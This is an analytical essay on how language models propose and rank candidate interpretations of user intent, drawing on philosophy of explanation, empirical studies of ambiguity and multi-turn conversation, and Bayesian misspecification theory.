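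Some philosophers doubt that language models infer explanations. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue that models produce likely sequences of words, which look like inference to the best explanation because the training text is full of people's explanations. Asked why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model might mention a weak battery and thick oil, then conclude that the battery is the likelier cause "based on your description". On their account, the model adds this conclusion because people who write about car trouble usually end that way. They also criticize models for *over-abduction*, which means offering an explanation when a careful person would ask for more information.

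Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, reaches a more favourable view. He gave 160 of the short-story items to 120 people and eight models. The models tended to write more reasoning on items that took people longer, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.55 after he controlled for item length. People got 82.5 per cent right on the items that DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly and 47.8 per cent on the ones it missed. Arthur argues that a model reciting memorised answers would have scored nearly perfectly, so the shared errors suggest reasoning.

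However, this evidence does not settle the dispute, because a system that had learned human patterns of explanation but did not reason might also struggle with the same problems as people. The one model without special training in reasoning showed the weakest correlation, but its difference from DeepSeek-R1, the closest comparison, was not statistically significant. The experiment also tested only the choice between two supplied candidates, one of which was always correct.

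Part of the disagreement is about definitions. He, Wu and colleagues (2025) object in *GEAR* that IBE never specifies what "best" means, so test designers pick one official answer and mark the others wrong. They found that four popular benchmarks would reject about 80 per cent of equally plausible hypotheses. They prefer Peirce's sense of abduction, in which the task is to generate hypotheses.

The bad-lot objection applies whether a model compares explanations or merely continues the text. If it compares explanations, it can consider only the candidates it has. If it merely continues the text, it has, in effect, one candidate. That candidate always ranks first, so the second factor is 1, and the system is right exactly as often as that candidate is the true intent.

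In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) separately argues that models favour *lovely* explanations over *likely* ones because developers train them to write text that people find compelling. In Lipton's later work, which is the source of these terms, lovely explanations are elegant and satisfying, while likely ones are probably true. In Chacón Sartori's experiments, a model had to improve the settings of a compiler, a program that translates code for a computer to run, and of a machine-learning algorithm. Its explanations were coherent in both cases. With the compiler, where causes are hard to observe, the rate of successful changes was 31 percentage points higher than the rate of correct explanations. With the learning algorithm, where more is observable, the rate of correct explanations was 30 points higher than the rate of successful changes.

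This is good evidence that a fluent explanation can be wrong. It is weaker evidence for the charge itself, because the model never had to choose between an attractive explanation and a more probable one. Simplicity is part of what makes an explanation attractive, and the findings on it are mixed. In *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025), GPT-4 followed the simpler of two rules when its examples fitted both. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) documents the opposite mistake, where a model finds the one rule that explains every observation and then adds a second that explains nothing more. If the charge is true, it would matter most for users with untidy reasons, such as someone who wants a report shortened except for the appendix that a lawyer insisted on.

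### Privilege in guessing what people want

Van Fraassen saw no reason to think that people have a talent for theorising about quarks, but other people's wants are a much easier subject. People constantly write down what they want, in requests, complaints, reviews and letters to advice columns, and language models learn from this writing. Nobody can look up the true theory of matter, but developers can test the no-privilege premise for intents by asking users whether a system understood them.

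The most striking result in favour of privilege concerns social norms. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used 555 Americans' ratings of how appropriate various behaviours are, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. GPT-4.5 estimated the average rating for each of 555 scenarios, and its estimates were closer to the average than any single participant's ratings. Three later models beat between 96.0 and 98.7 per cent of participants. The comparison slightly favours the models, because the participants were giving their own opinions rather than predicting the average.

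A good estimate of the average gives a system a sensible prior, much like the "average, reasonable human" in OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, but it doesn't show what a particular user wants. The models' errors were also correlated, so a second model may well make the same mistakes as the first. Some of the errors were odd, such as GPT-4.5 rating the appropriateness of waving to a friend in one's own room at 3.0 out of 9, when people rated it 7.7.

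Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring how well models guess unstated intent in *What Prompts Don't Say*. They collected 60 requirements that a developer might have for an AI system that explains code, advises travellers or writes product descriptions. They left some of these out of the prompt and checked whether the output met them anyway. In 41.1 per cent of cases, a model met the unstated requirement more than 98 per cent of the time. The share was 70.7 per cent for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but 22.9 per cent for those that apply under certain conditions, such as warning travellers about the weather.

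The models in that study are old, and the strongest of them guessed best, so current models probably do better. But the researchers discarded requirements that were too specific and took many of the others from a language model's suggestions, so their list leans towards requirements that a model can generate. A model can also meet a requirement by default, without having considered it. In 2024, an update to GPT-4o changed its default style and made it 48 per cent less likely to write text that was easy to skim, although what developers wanted had not changed.

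Privilege should be weakest for people whose wants and customs seldom appear in writing. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models' estimates with survey ratings of 150 scenarios in 90 societies. The models underestimated the differences between societies by more than half, and for many scenarios their estimates were only weakly related to how disapproving each society was. None reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, in English or in Arabic. They were more accurate about kissing and flirting than about talking or reading a newspaper, perhaps because people write more openly about cultural differences in what counts as vulgar.

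When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the fourth model's ratings were second closest to its US estimates. A user whose customs differ from that default has less reason to expect the system's list of possible intents to include the right one. The models' estimates were also somewhat more accurate for more developed societies, but most of this difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for how unusual each society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied.

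Models sometimes infer a relevant fact about a user but do not use it. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026), models that could infer a user's background from cues in the conversation often failed to apply it in their answers, for example when choosing units of measurement. Guiding them through the reasoning step by step closed the gap between inferring the background and applying it.

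Privilege should also fail for tasks that depend on private facts. Training can teach an assistant that people worry about confidential material, but not that this user is about to send this report to another company. The no-privilege premise is therefore false for common requests from people whose habits are well documented, and close to true for unusual conditions and for people about whom little is written. Average coverage can hide this difference. If coverage is 0.95 for nine requests in ten and 0.30 for the tenth, the average is about 0.89, which is far too high for the tenth.

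### Does good ranking show good proposing?

Lipton held that scientists need largely true background theories to rank theories reliably, and so must often have proposed true ones. He accepted that people sometimes fail to think of an answer but recognise it at once when someone suggests it, as the slave boy in Plato's *Meno* does with a geometry problem. If his argument also holds for language models, a developer who found that a model ranks intents reliably could conclude that it must be fairly good at proposing them.

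The argument does not carry over to language models. A scientific community's background knowledge consists of theories it once proposed itself, whereas a language model gets most of its background knowledge from text that people wrote. A model could therefore rank hypotheses well without ever having proposed a true one. The two abilities might still go together, because both draw on the same training, but how closely is an empirical question.

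Medical diagnosis provides the clearest comparison. When Salimi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a list of possible diagnoses, it put the right one in its top three 98.7 per cent of the time. When it had to come up with the diagnoses itself, the figure was 63.0 per cent. Weaker models scored lower on both tasks, down to 70.0 and 32.0 per cent for the smallest. This fits a modest version of Lipton's claim, since models that ranked diagnoses better generally also proposed them better, but a developer who saw only the 98.7 per cent figure would greatly overestimate how often GPT-5.4 proposes the right diagnosis. The gap is less clear for everyday stories. GPT-5.4's own explanations beat human-written ones in 71.3 per cent of comparisons, but those tests score proposing and choosing differently, so the results are hard to compare.

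Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, show how such a gap can arise. They trained eight models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and checked after each round of training whether the models could state a fact and whether they could confirm it. The models learned to confirm facts before they learned to state them. With too little training data, they could confirm facts well above chance but hardly ever state them. Further training on unrelated facts damaged their ability to state facts more than their ability to confirm them. Leading commercial models showed the same order with real data. They could neither state nor confirm the least documented facts, could only confirm somewhat better documented ones, and could do both for the best documented.

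The assistant with the forty-page report can recognise the worry about confidentiality but cannot think of it unprompted. A checklist or a hint from the user would fix this. Neither would help if an intent were so poorly documented that the assistant could not recognise it even when prompted.

Even a model that is given all the options may leave some out. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, gave models fifteen words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models were much better at judging the words one at a time than at listing all those that fitted. GPT-5.1 scored 0.93 out of 1 for judging and 0.67 for listing. Letting it reason first raised both scores to about 0.98, which suggests that the failure on this task came from answering without reasoning.

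Reasoning helped less when the models had to write tests that accept every correct solution to a programming problem. Claude Opus 4.8's tests improved from 0.65 to 0.86, still below the 0.96 it scored when judging solutions directly, and GPT-5.1's tests did not improve. No short rule generates all of a user's possible intents, so they are more like the correct solutions than the double letters. Checking a list of them afterwards may not help much either. When models reviewed word lists containing planted errors, the rate at which they flagged errors exceeded their false-alarm rate by 30 percentage points for wrongly included words, but by only 9 points for missing words.

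Floridi and colleagues describe models as useful for brainstorming but unable to verify anything. These results contradict that view less than they seem to, because verification there means checking a claim against the world, while the experiments measured whether a model could apply a rule, judge code or recognise a fact from its training. Only the user can verify an intent in Floridi and colleagues' stronger sense.

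Using one model both to propose intents and to rank them has another drawback. In *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?* (2025), models preferred explanations they had generated themselves. The study was about social bias, but if the same holds for intents, a model will rank its own proposals too highly relative to any intent that the user or another system adds.

### How intents differ from scientific theories

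An assistant can ask the user what they want, whereas scientists have no one to ask which theory is true. This is the best reason to think that the bad-lot objection matters less for intents than for theories. But the system has to realise that it should ask. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that the wording of an ambiguous request contains the competing readings, whereas nothing in the wording shows that information is missing, and users rarely know what a model lacks.

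In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), agents that research a question and write a report on it received queries that lacked key information, and most often answered without any sign of having noticed. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. Some of the gaps they missed may have been minor enough to fill sensibly. The form of a clarifying question also matters. "Do you have a page limit, or is this for a lay reader?" offers the user only the two wrong candidates, and a user in a hurry may pick one. "What will you use the shorter version for?" could lead the user to mention the other company.

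A slightly wrong guess about the user's intent may also be good enough. If the assistant writes a summary for a lay reader but the user wanted one for a busy manager, the draft may still work. Suppose that in 30 per cent of the cases where the top candidate is wrong, acting on it satisfies the user anyway. The system with a reliability of 0.57 then succeeds 0.57 + 0.43 × 0.30 ≈ 0.70 of the time. Scientific realists similarly settle for theories that are approximately true. But no summary that keeps the client price list would be close enough for the user with the confidential report.

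Sometimes there is no true intent to find. Yang and colleagues note that a task has no fixed set of requirements, because developers have different priorities. An individual may also be undecided. Someone who asks for a shorter report may have no view about the footnotes until the assistant mentions them. Coverage is then undefined for that detail, and van Fraassen's objection does not apply, because it depends on there being a truth that the candidates might miss. The choice of candidates still matters, since people tend to choose from the options they are given.

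The last difference makes the problem worse. A scientist can work with a theory for years without believing it, and drop it when a better one comes along. An assistant can treat a draft the same way, but it cannot take back an email. Like the doctor in Lipton's drug example, it needs to know how likely its guess is to be right before it takes an action it can't undo. If p is the probability that the guess is right, acting on it is worthwhile on average only if the harm from a wrong guess is less than p/(1 − p) times the benefit from a right one. At the reported confidence of 0.95, the assistant would send the report even if a mistake did almost 19 times as much harm as success did good. At the true probability of 0.57, it should send the report only if the harm is less than about 1.3 times the benefit.

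## How candidate intents are generated and how often the right one is left out

Which intents a system leaves out, and how often, depends first on where its candidates come from. Designers can write a list in advance, a language model can propose interpretations of a request, or a system can add and drop candidates as a conversation goes on.

### Lists fixed by designers

Designers can inspect a fixed list, and a program can compare every entry every time, so no candidate drops out by chance. In *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026) used such a list to study assistants that help people find, for example, a cheap hotel in the east of a city. Each candidate was a combination of requirements that the database could satisfy. They excluded dialogues in which the user wanted a combination outside the list, because the assistant could never have found it. That makes sense in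 an experiment, but a deployed assistant will have users who want combinations outside its list.

People's wants vary too much for most lists of candidate intents to cover. A robot that collects ingredients for a cake may have to allow for a gluten allergy or a preference for strawberries, and *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) calls such variation "challenging, if not impossible" for designers to anticipate. Combining ten yes-or-no preferences gives 1,024 candidates, but these still cover only the ten preferences the designers thought of.

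### Asking a language model for interpretations

A language model can propose intents that no designer listed, but it misses many if developers rely on prompting alone. Saparina and Lapata asked models for up to five interpretations of a question, each with an answer, and compared the answers with those that annotators considered valid. On the ambiguous questions in Ambrosia, one of their datasets, which consists of questions answered by querying a database, GPT-5.4 gave 50.3 per cent of the valid answers at the highest of three levels of reasoning effort and 45.6 per cent at the lowest. At the highest level, it found every valid answer for only 16.0 per cent of the questions. These figures somewhat understate how many interpretations it found, because a correct interpretation doesn't count if the model then writes a faulty database query.

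Saparina and Lapata then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3 4B, by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many responses and learns from the rewards they earn. The formulas for their two rewards are:

Ambiguous question: recall = valid answers found / all valid answers

Clear question: precision = valid answers found / all answers given

Suppose the request for horror films and thrillers has two valid answers, and the model gives both plus a wrong one. Its recall is still 2/2, so the wrong answer isn't penalized. If the model gives three answers to a clear question and one is right, its precision is only 1/3. For questions with free-text answers, the reward also includes partial credit for overlapping words.

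The table compares this training with prompting the same small model and with training it to imitate example answers. Each cell gives recall on ambiguous questions, then full coverage, which is the percentage of those questions for which the model found every valid answer.

| Dataset | Prompting | Imitating examples | Recall and precision rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abg-CoQA (questions about a passage) | 62.3 / 45.5 | 48.1 / 20.3 | 78.1 / 61.0 |
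| Ambrosia (database questions) | 22.5 / 3.8 | 68.5 / 58.8 | 82.4 / 74.1 |
| AmbiQT (database questions, no training on this dataset) | 20.5 / 9.3 | 32.9 / 9.1 | 66.9 / 49.1 |

Of the two measures, recall is closer to coverage. If a user is equally likely to mean any of the annotated interpretations, a recall of 82.4 per cent means that the model's list leads to the answer the user wanted 82.4 per cent of the time. On AmbiQT, where the model had to apply its training on Ambrosia to unfamiliar databases, it would miss that answer a third of the time. Real coverage is lower, because some users mean something that no annotator recorded.

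The limit of five interpretations does little harm on Abg-CoQA and Ambrosia, where no ambiguous question has more than four valid answers. It matters more on AmbigQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, about 7 per cent of which have more than five interpretations. One has 41, so a list of five could include at most 12 per cent of them. Duplicates also reduce the number of distinct candidates. When the trained model interpreted the request for horror films and thrillers, four of its five entries expressed the same intent in slightly different database code, so the list contained only two distinct candidates.

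### How a precision reward can suppress a rare intent

The precision reward penalises a rare meaning that annotators overlooked just as it penalises an invented one. Annotators who read "shorten this report" would probably all take it to be about length, and so label the request as clear. A model that lists only length then gets a reward of 1, while a model that also lists removing confidential material gets 1/2. Many such examples train the model to leave out the second interpretation, even though some users mean it.

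The strength of this effect depends on how many training questions have a "clear" label. Suppose a model can think of a common and a rare interpretation but cannot tell whether annotators accepted both or only the common one. Let r be the share of questions for which they accepted both. The expected rewards are:

Listing both: r × 1 + (1 − r) × 1/2 = (1 + r)/2

Listing only the common one: r × 1/2 + (1 − r) × 1 = 1 − r/2

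Listing both interpretations gives the higher score only if r is above one half. In the original training data for Abg-CoQA, about 11 per cent of the questions are ambiguous, so r is about 0.11. At that value, listing both scores about 0.56 and listing only the common interpretation scores about 0.94.

Saparina and Lapata avoided this by repeating ambiguous examples until they outnumbered clear ones three to one. At that ratio (r = 0.75), the model in this calculation receives a reward of 0.88 for listing both and 0.63 for listing one. Without the repetition, full coverage fell from 61.0 to 15.5 per cent on Abg-CoQA and from 74.1 to 9.2 per cent on Ambrosia, while precision on ambiguous questions rose above 80 per cent. They attribute the drop in coverage to the many easy questions on which the model was rewarded for giving one answer.

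On clear questions in Abg-CoQA, rebalancing reduced the share of the model's answers that were right from 82.1 to 40.7 per cent. Saparina and Lapata think this trade-off is worthwhile where safety matters, because an unnecessary interpretation does less harm than silently committing to the wrong one. But rebalancing only repeats existing examples, so it cannot add an interpretation that every annotator missed.

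### Repeated samples that agree with each other

A system can also collect candidates by asking a model the same question several times. If the samples are independent and each has a probability q of expressing a given interpretation, the chance that N samples all miss it is (1 − q)^N. For an interpretation with q = 0.1, doubling the number of samples from five to ten should lower that chance from 59 per cent to 35 per cent.

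Drawing more samples helped very little when Saparina and Lapata tried it on Qwen3 4B without their training. On Ambrosia's ambiguous questions, the model found 21.2 per cent of the valid answers with one sample and 24.2 per cent with either five or ten. Even with ten samples, it never found all the valid answers to a question. On Abg-CoQA, recall rose from 35.0 per cent with one sample to 41.9 with five and 43.8 with ten. Asking for several answers in a single response gave higher recall on Abg-CoQA, 58.5 per cent, probably because the model had its earlier answers in context and could avoid repeating them, but it made no difference on Ambrosia.

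So q must have been close to zero for most of the missing interpretations. This may be partly due to the sampling settings, which discarded the least likely words at each step and so could have ruled out an interpretation that begins in an unusual way. The test also used only one small model, and larger models may vary more. Still, a developer should not take agreement among ten samples as evidence that a request has only one meaning.

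### Proposing candidates and filtering them

A system that watches someone act can keep proposing new candidates as evidence comes in. Tan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, studied this with a game called Block Words, in which an observer watches someone stack lettered blocks and guesses the word. The nine to eleven blocks in a round can spell roughly 150 to 800 English words. A program could evaluate all of them after every move, but this takes a lot of computation, and people clearly don't do it. Tan and colleagues' program considers only a few words at a time. After each move, it does the following:

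1. It proposes N words that would complete a stack, using statistics about which letters tend to follow each other.
2. It simulates how someone spelling each of these words would move the blocks, and gives more weight to words that explain the moves so far.
3. It updates the weights of its earlier guesses in light of the latest move.
4. It draws N guesses from the combined set, favouring those with more weight, and merges duplicates.

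In simplified form, the weight of a newly proposed word g is:

w(g) = P(g) P(e | g) / Q(g)

The numerator is the prior times the likelihood, as in Bayes' rule, and Q(g) is the probability of proposing the word. Dividing by Q(g) keeps a word from gaining weight just because the program is likely to propose it. Suppose the player puts "i" on top of "nk" and the program proposes "pink". If the player then puts "t" on top of "p", "pink" loses most of its weight, because someone spelling it would not cover a letter they need.

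This correction applies only to words that the program proposes. Tan and colleagues measured the effect of weak proposals by comparing a version that completed a random stack, favouring word-like stacks, with one that focused on the most recent moves. With two guesses at a time, the true word received an average probability of 0.115 from the random version and 0.153 from the focused one. With fifty guesses, the figures were 0.160 and 0.176. More guesses therefore made up for much of the weakness, whereas taking ten samples from Qwen3 4B did not. The gain also depended on the Bayesian filter, since without it the random version stayed near 0.07 however many guesses it made.

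Early moves could mislead both people and the program. In one round, the first few moves suggested "atom" and "custom" but were only a step towards another word, and both people and the program kept giving those two words high probability. The program mostly avoided this mistake when it tracked more guesses, because it proposed new ones after every move. People kept their first guesses for longer.

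### Goals from open-ended dialogue

Letter statistics can complete a word but cannot suggest what someone wants for dinner. GOOD, short for "goals from open-ended dialogue", uses a language model as the proposer instead. Ma and colleagues designed it for *open-universe assistance games*, in which a person has an unknown number of goals that can change during the interaction. An item on a shopping list, for instance, stops being a goal once it is in the cart. GOOD repeats four steps:

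- *Propose.* A language model reads the latest dialogue and the current candidates, and writes a few new goal sets. Each is a list of up to eight things the person may want. A placeholder called "Baseline" stands for anything not listed.
- *Prune.* The model removes goal sets that seem irrelevant, unsafe or repetitive, and the program drops sets that have lost too many comparisons.
- *Rank.* The model compares pairs of goal sets and chooses the likelier one. A clear result adds 2 to the winner's win score and 2 to the loser's loss score. If both seem likely, each gains 1 win point, and if neither does, each gains 1 loss point.
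- *Act.* The agent acts on goal sets with a high and fairly certain win rate, or continues the conversation.

The program estimates the win rate as (W + 1)/(W + L + 2), where W and L are the win and loss scores. In the experiments, a goal set needed an estimate of at least 0.85 and a variance of at most 0.02. Two clear wins and no losses give 5/6, or 0.83, which is too low. Three give 7/8, or 0.875, with a variance of 0.012, which meets both thresholds. For the forty-page report, "cut it to ten pages" could meet them by beating "remove the appendices", "drop the charts" and "use simpler words", even if the model never proposed removing confidential material. The placeholder helps only if the model detects that none of these goals fits.

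An intent can also drop out after the model has proposed it. A rare goal may look irrelevant and be pruned before the user has explained it. The program compares only 30 per cent of the possible pairs of goal sets. Ten goal sets make 45 pairs, so each set is in fewer than three comparisons per round on average, and a good set proposed late may have to wait for its third win. The model that chooses actions also receives the conversation, so it can still act on a condition the user has stated even if no goal set contains it.

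An earlier version, in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, had a more explicit rule for when to propose new goals. The program estimated how likely the user's words would be from someone with each listed goal, and from someone with no specified goal. If the listed goals were "cocoa" and "noodles" and the user said "I'd like something refreshing", the words would be most likely from someone with no specified goal, so the program would look for new candidates.

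Ma and colleagues compared GOOD with an agent that chose its actions based on the full conversation without tracking goals. The agents either shopped for groceries or controlled a simulated household robot. A language model scored how well the resulting cart or actions suited the user, and the table gives these scores as percentages.

| Task and model | Full conversation, no goals | GOOD with pairwise ranking | GOOD with a simple prompt for ranking |
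|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries, GPT-4.1-mini | 75.5 | 80.4 | 84.1 |
| Groceries, o4-mini | 78.3 | 82.7 | 78.3 |
| Robot, GPT-4.1-mini | 31.5 | 66.4 | 54.0 |
| Robot, o4-mini | 44.6 | 69.2 | 66.8 |

Human raters, who saw some of the GPT-4.1-mini runs, also preferred GOOD. They scored pairwise ranking at 74.8 per cent for groceries and 63.5 per cent for the robot, and the agent without goals at 65.1 and 43.8 per cent.

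The scores show that tracking goals can improve the outcome, but they don't measure coverage, because nobody checked whether the user's actual goals were among the candidates. In the robot task, the agent without goals often got stuck repeating questions or useless actions, so much of GOOD's advantage there may come from keeping the agent on task. The earlier version had a smaller advantage. Human raters found no significant improvement over an agent without goals in either task. In both studies, a language model played the users from a short written profile, and simulated users may be easier to understand than real ones.

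### Early commitment in conversation

Language models often do worse in longer conversations, even though these give them more evidence and more chances to propose the right intent. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them over several turns. Models often attempted a full solution before they had all the pieces, and those that did so early performed worse. Laban and colleagues suspect the early attempts contained wrong assumptions that conflicted with what the user said later.

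*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models and put the pieces in a more natural order. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced, fell from 96.3 to 49.4 per cent on database questions and from 94.5 to 69.6 per cent on maths problems. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, which was trained to reason, also fell from 94.4 to 43.6 per cent on the database questions.

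Liu and colleagues consider early assumptions reasonable in themselves, because users expect a provisional answer rather than a string of questions. They blame the drop on missing information. They think people say so little that a model has to assume they mean what an average user would mean, and that a larger model only gets better at guessing what the average user wants.

Liu and colleagues' own results fit this explanation only partly, because the simulated user eventually reveals every piece of the request. They had a second model rewrite the conversation as one complete request, following rules it had drawn from a few earlier failures, which raised GPT-5.2's average score from 48.5 to 72.6 per cent. The rewriting could not have helped so much if the conversation had lacked the necessary facts. A failure to revise early assumptions explains the results better. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their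 Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) provides further support. When a model's earlier replies were removed from the conversation and the user's messages were kept, performance on maths problems partly recovered. In the cases that improved, the model's earlier replies had often confused it.

The size of the drop may not carry over to ordinary use. The simulated users did not object when a model assumed something wrong, whereas a real user who sees a bad first draft will often complain.

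But a complaint does not identify which assumption the assistant should drop. Morosini and colleagues treat a conversation as a series of constraints that each remove candidates. Suppose a user who wants a flight says "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records "before 6 p.m." This removes the right flight, and every later question only narrows down the wrong ones. When the user rejects a proposed flight, the assistant can detect that something is wrong but not which constraint caused it.

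Their method, Loci, works backwards from the candidates. If a certain flight were the right one, then every recorded constraint that rules it out would have to be a mistake. Loci gives each candidate a probability on this basis, and then adds up the probabilities of all the candidates that a constraint rules out:

c_i = Σ b(x) [1 − ℓ_i(x)]

Here b(x) is the probability of candidate x after the rejection, and ℓ_i(x) is 1 if x satisfies recorded constraint i and 0 otherwise. The result, c_i, is the probability that constraint i is a mistake.

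Suppose the assistant has recorded "before 6 p.m.", "direct" and "under $300", and the user rejects the only flight that satisfies all three. Of the two remaining flights, the first violates only the time constraint and the second satisfies only the time constraint. If the assistant assigns each constraint a 90 per cent chance of being right and treats the two flights as equally likely beforehand, their weights are 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 and 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009. The first flight therefore has a probability of 90 per cent, which is also the probability that the time constraint is wrong. The assistant can drop that constraint or check it with the user, and keep the other two.

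Morosini and colleagues tested this in a guessing game in which one language model questioned another about a hidden animal, food, object or place. After a wrong guess, an assistant that used Loci needed an average of 8.1 further interactions to find the answer, while one that started over needed 41.8. They also asked the questioning model, Llama 3.1 8B, to find its own misreadings. The assistant checked suspected constraints with the user in the same way in both cases, and recovery took 41 per cent fewer interactions with the constraints Loci flagged than with those the model flagged. One possible reason is that the misunderstanding that caused the error also affects the model's search for it.

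Loci assumes that the right answer is on the original list, so that undoing a mistake can bring it back. If the answer was never there, Loci will still look for a faulty constraint and may throw out a correct one. Morosini and colleagues suggest generating new candidates during the conversation but leave this to future work.

### The users and requests most at risk

None of these studies compares how often systems miss the intents of different groups of users. Liu and colleagues argue that people who differ from the average user fare worst, but they did not test this, and they concede that the simulated users in current benchmarks all behave in much the same way. Ma and colleagues included unusual users, such as a shopper who chooses dinner by tarot readings and one who cannot tolerate slimy or strongly scented food, but they report only averages over all profiles. Eriksson and colleagues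 come closest, finding that models underestimate differences between societies, but they studied social norms rather than lists of possible intents.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, all three models' scores fell most when an instruction to carry out an action or query a database arrived in pieces. GPT-5.2 fell from 90.2 to 35.6 per cent on actions, more than twice its loss on maths problems. Yang and colleagues found that models also do poorly on unstated requirements that apply only under certain conditions. Tan and colleagues expected rare goals to be hard to propose too, so they gave some rounds of their word game uncommon answers such as "aft" and "chump". A shopper's rare goal is harder to reach than a rare word in this game, because the shopper may never say anything that points to it, whereas each new block narrows down the possible answers.

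## What Bayesian updating does when every candidate is wrong

Posterior probabilities over the proposed candidates add up to one, so if the system has not proposed the true intent, it can only move probability among wrong candidates, whatever the user does.

When the user with the forty-page report mentioned an outside recipient, the assistant's posteriors were one third for a page limit and two thirds for a lay reader. Suppose the user had instead written "legal has to see it first". Users with either intent would hardly ever write this, so the likelihoods are 0.001 and 0.003 instead of 0.1 and 0.3. With the same priors, the posteriors are still one third and two thirds, because the message is a hundred times less likely under both candidates and dividing by the total cancels that factor.

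The posterior shows only which candidate is ahead and by how much. A system could also keep the total from before the division, which is 0.18 for the first message and 0.0018 for the second. Some robots use this kind of information to estimate their situational confidence, meaning how well their best hypothesis explains what a person is doing.

### The closest wrong candidate

With enough evidence, the candidate that comes out ahead is normally the one whose predictions are closest to the user's actual behaviour. Statisticians measure this closeness with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

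D(p₀ ‖ p) = Σ p₀(x) log( p₀(x) / p(x) )

Here p₀(x) is the true probability that the user does x, p(x) is the probability a candidate assigns to x, and log is the natural logarithm. The divergence is zero if the candidate's probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise.

Suppose the assistant repeatedly offers the user two drafts, and the user picks the shorter one half the time for reasons unrelated to length. A candidate that predicts the user will pick the shorter draft 60 per cent of the time has a divergence of 0.5 log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.4), or about 0.0204. One that predicts 55 per cent has a divergence of about 0.0050.

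The difference between these two numbers determines how fast the odds shift toward the better candidate. Each choice raises that candidate's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the other's, by an average of 0.0204 − 0.0050 = 0.0154. After 1,000 choices the average total increase is 15.4, which corresponds to odds of nearly five million to one. The assistant would then be practically certain of the 55 per cent candidate, even though that candidate is false.

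Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a general version of this result that also covers infinite hypothesis spaces. As evidence accumulates, the posterior gathers near the hypothesis with the smallest divergence from the truth. Their theorem has four main conditions:

- The observations are independent of each other and come from the same distribution.
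- The smallest divergence is finite. A candidate's divergence is infinite if it gives zero probability to something the user sometimes does.
- The prior puts enough probability near the closest hypothesis.
- The hypothesis space is not too complex, which roughly means that a limited number of small regions can cover it.

In large hypothesis spaces, the third condition is not enough without something like the fourth. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2015) gives examples in which the prior covers the neighbourhood of the closest hypothesis but the posterior still fails to settle there. A short list of intents, each with a prior probability above zero, easily meets both conditions.

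The first condition is the doubtful one for intents, because users change their minds and react to the drafts they have seen. Ramamoorthi and colleagues extend the theory to observations that come from different distributions, but they call this extension preliminary. It also still assumes that the observations are independent, and those in a conversation are not.

### A posterior that moves away from the closest candidate

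Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found that the posterior can go wrong even in a simple curve-fitting problem. They tossed a fair coin to generate each point. On heads, the point had a random horizontal position between −1 and 1 and a height of zero plus noise. On tails, it lay exactly at (0, 0). The candidates were polynomial curves, from a flat line up to curves with fifty terms, and all assumed the same noise everywhere.

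The closest candidate is the flat line at zero, which is right about the average height and wrong only about the noise. It belongs to the simplest model, which had a substantial prior. Yet as the number of points grew, the posterior put most of its probability on increasingly complex curves that predicted new points badly. When Grünwald and van Ommen left out the points at (0, 0), which lie exactly on the correct line, ordinary Bayesian updating did very well.

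They call the cause *hypercompression*, which means that a weighted average of the candidates predicts the data better than the best single candidate. Each curve assumes one noise level for all the points. A mixture of many wiggly curves can agree at (0, 0) and disagree elsewhere, which imitates noise that varies from place to place, so the mixture scores well even though the curves in it are poor.

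The same could happen with intents. Several wrong intents might together predict what a user will say next quite well, even though each is a bad basis for action. An assistant that writes one draft usually has to choose one of them.

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to learn more slowly from the evidence. They raise the likelihood to a power η (eta), called the *learning rate*:

P(θ | e) = P(e | θ)^η P(θ) / ( Σ P(e | θ′)^η P(θ′) )

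At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the posterior never moves from the prior. Grünwald and van Ommen describe their method for choosing η, SafeBayes, step by step in the longer 2014 version of the paper:

1. Take a series of learning rates, starting at 1 and shrinking by a constant factor.
2. For each rate, go through the data in order and compute the posterior from the points seen so far.
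3. Calculate how badly a single hypothesis drawn at random from that posterior would predict the next point, on average.
4. Choose the rate with the smallest total error.

The method works because of the third step. Choosing η in the usual Bayesian way, which scores the mixture instead of single hypotheses, kept it close to 1 and did not improve predictions. In the curve-fitting example, SafeBayes set η to about 0.4 and predicted very well. When the model was correct, it did hardly any worse than ordinary updating.

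The experiments do not prove that the posterior would stay wrong forever, because they used finite sets of models and finite samples. In a related test with a single large model, the posterior eventually recovered, but only with far more data than a correct model would have needed.

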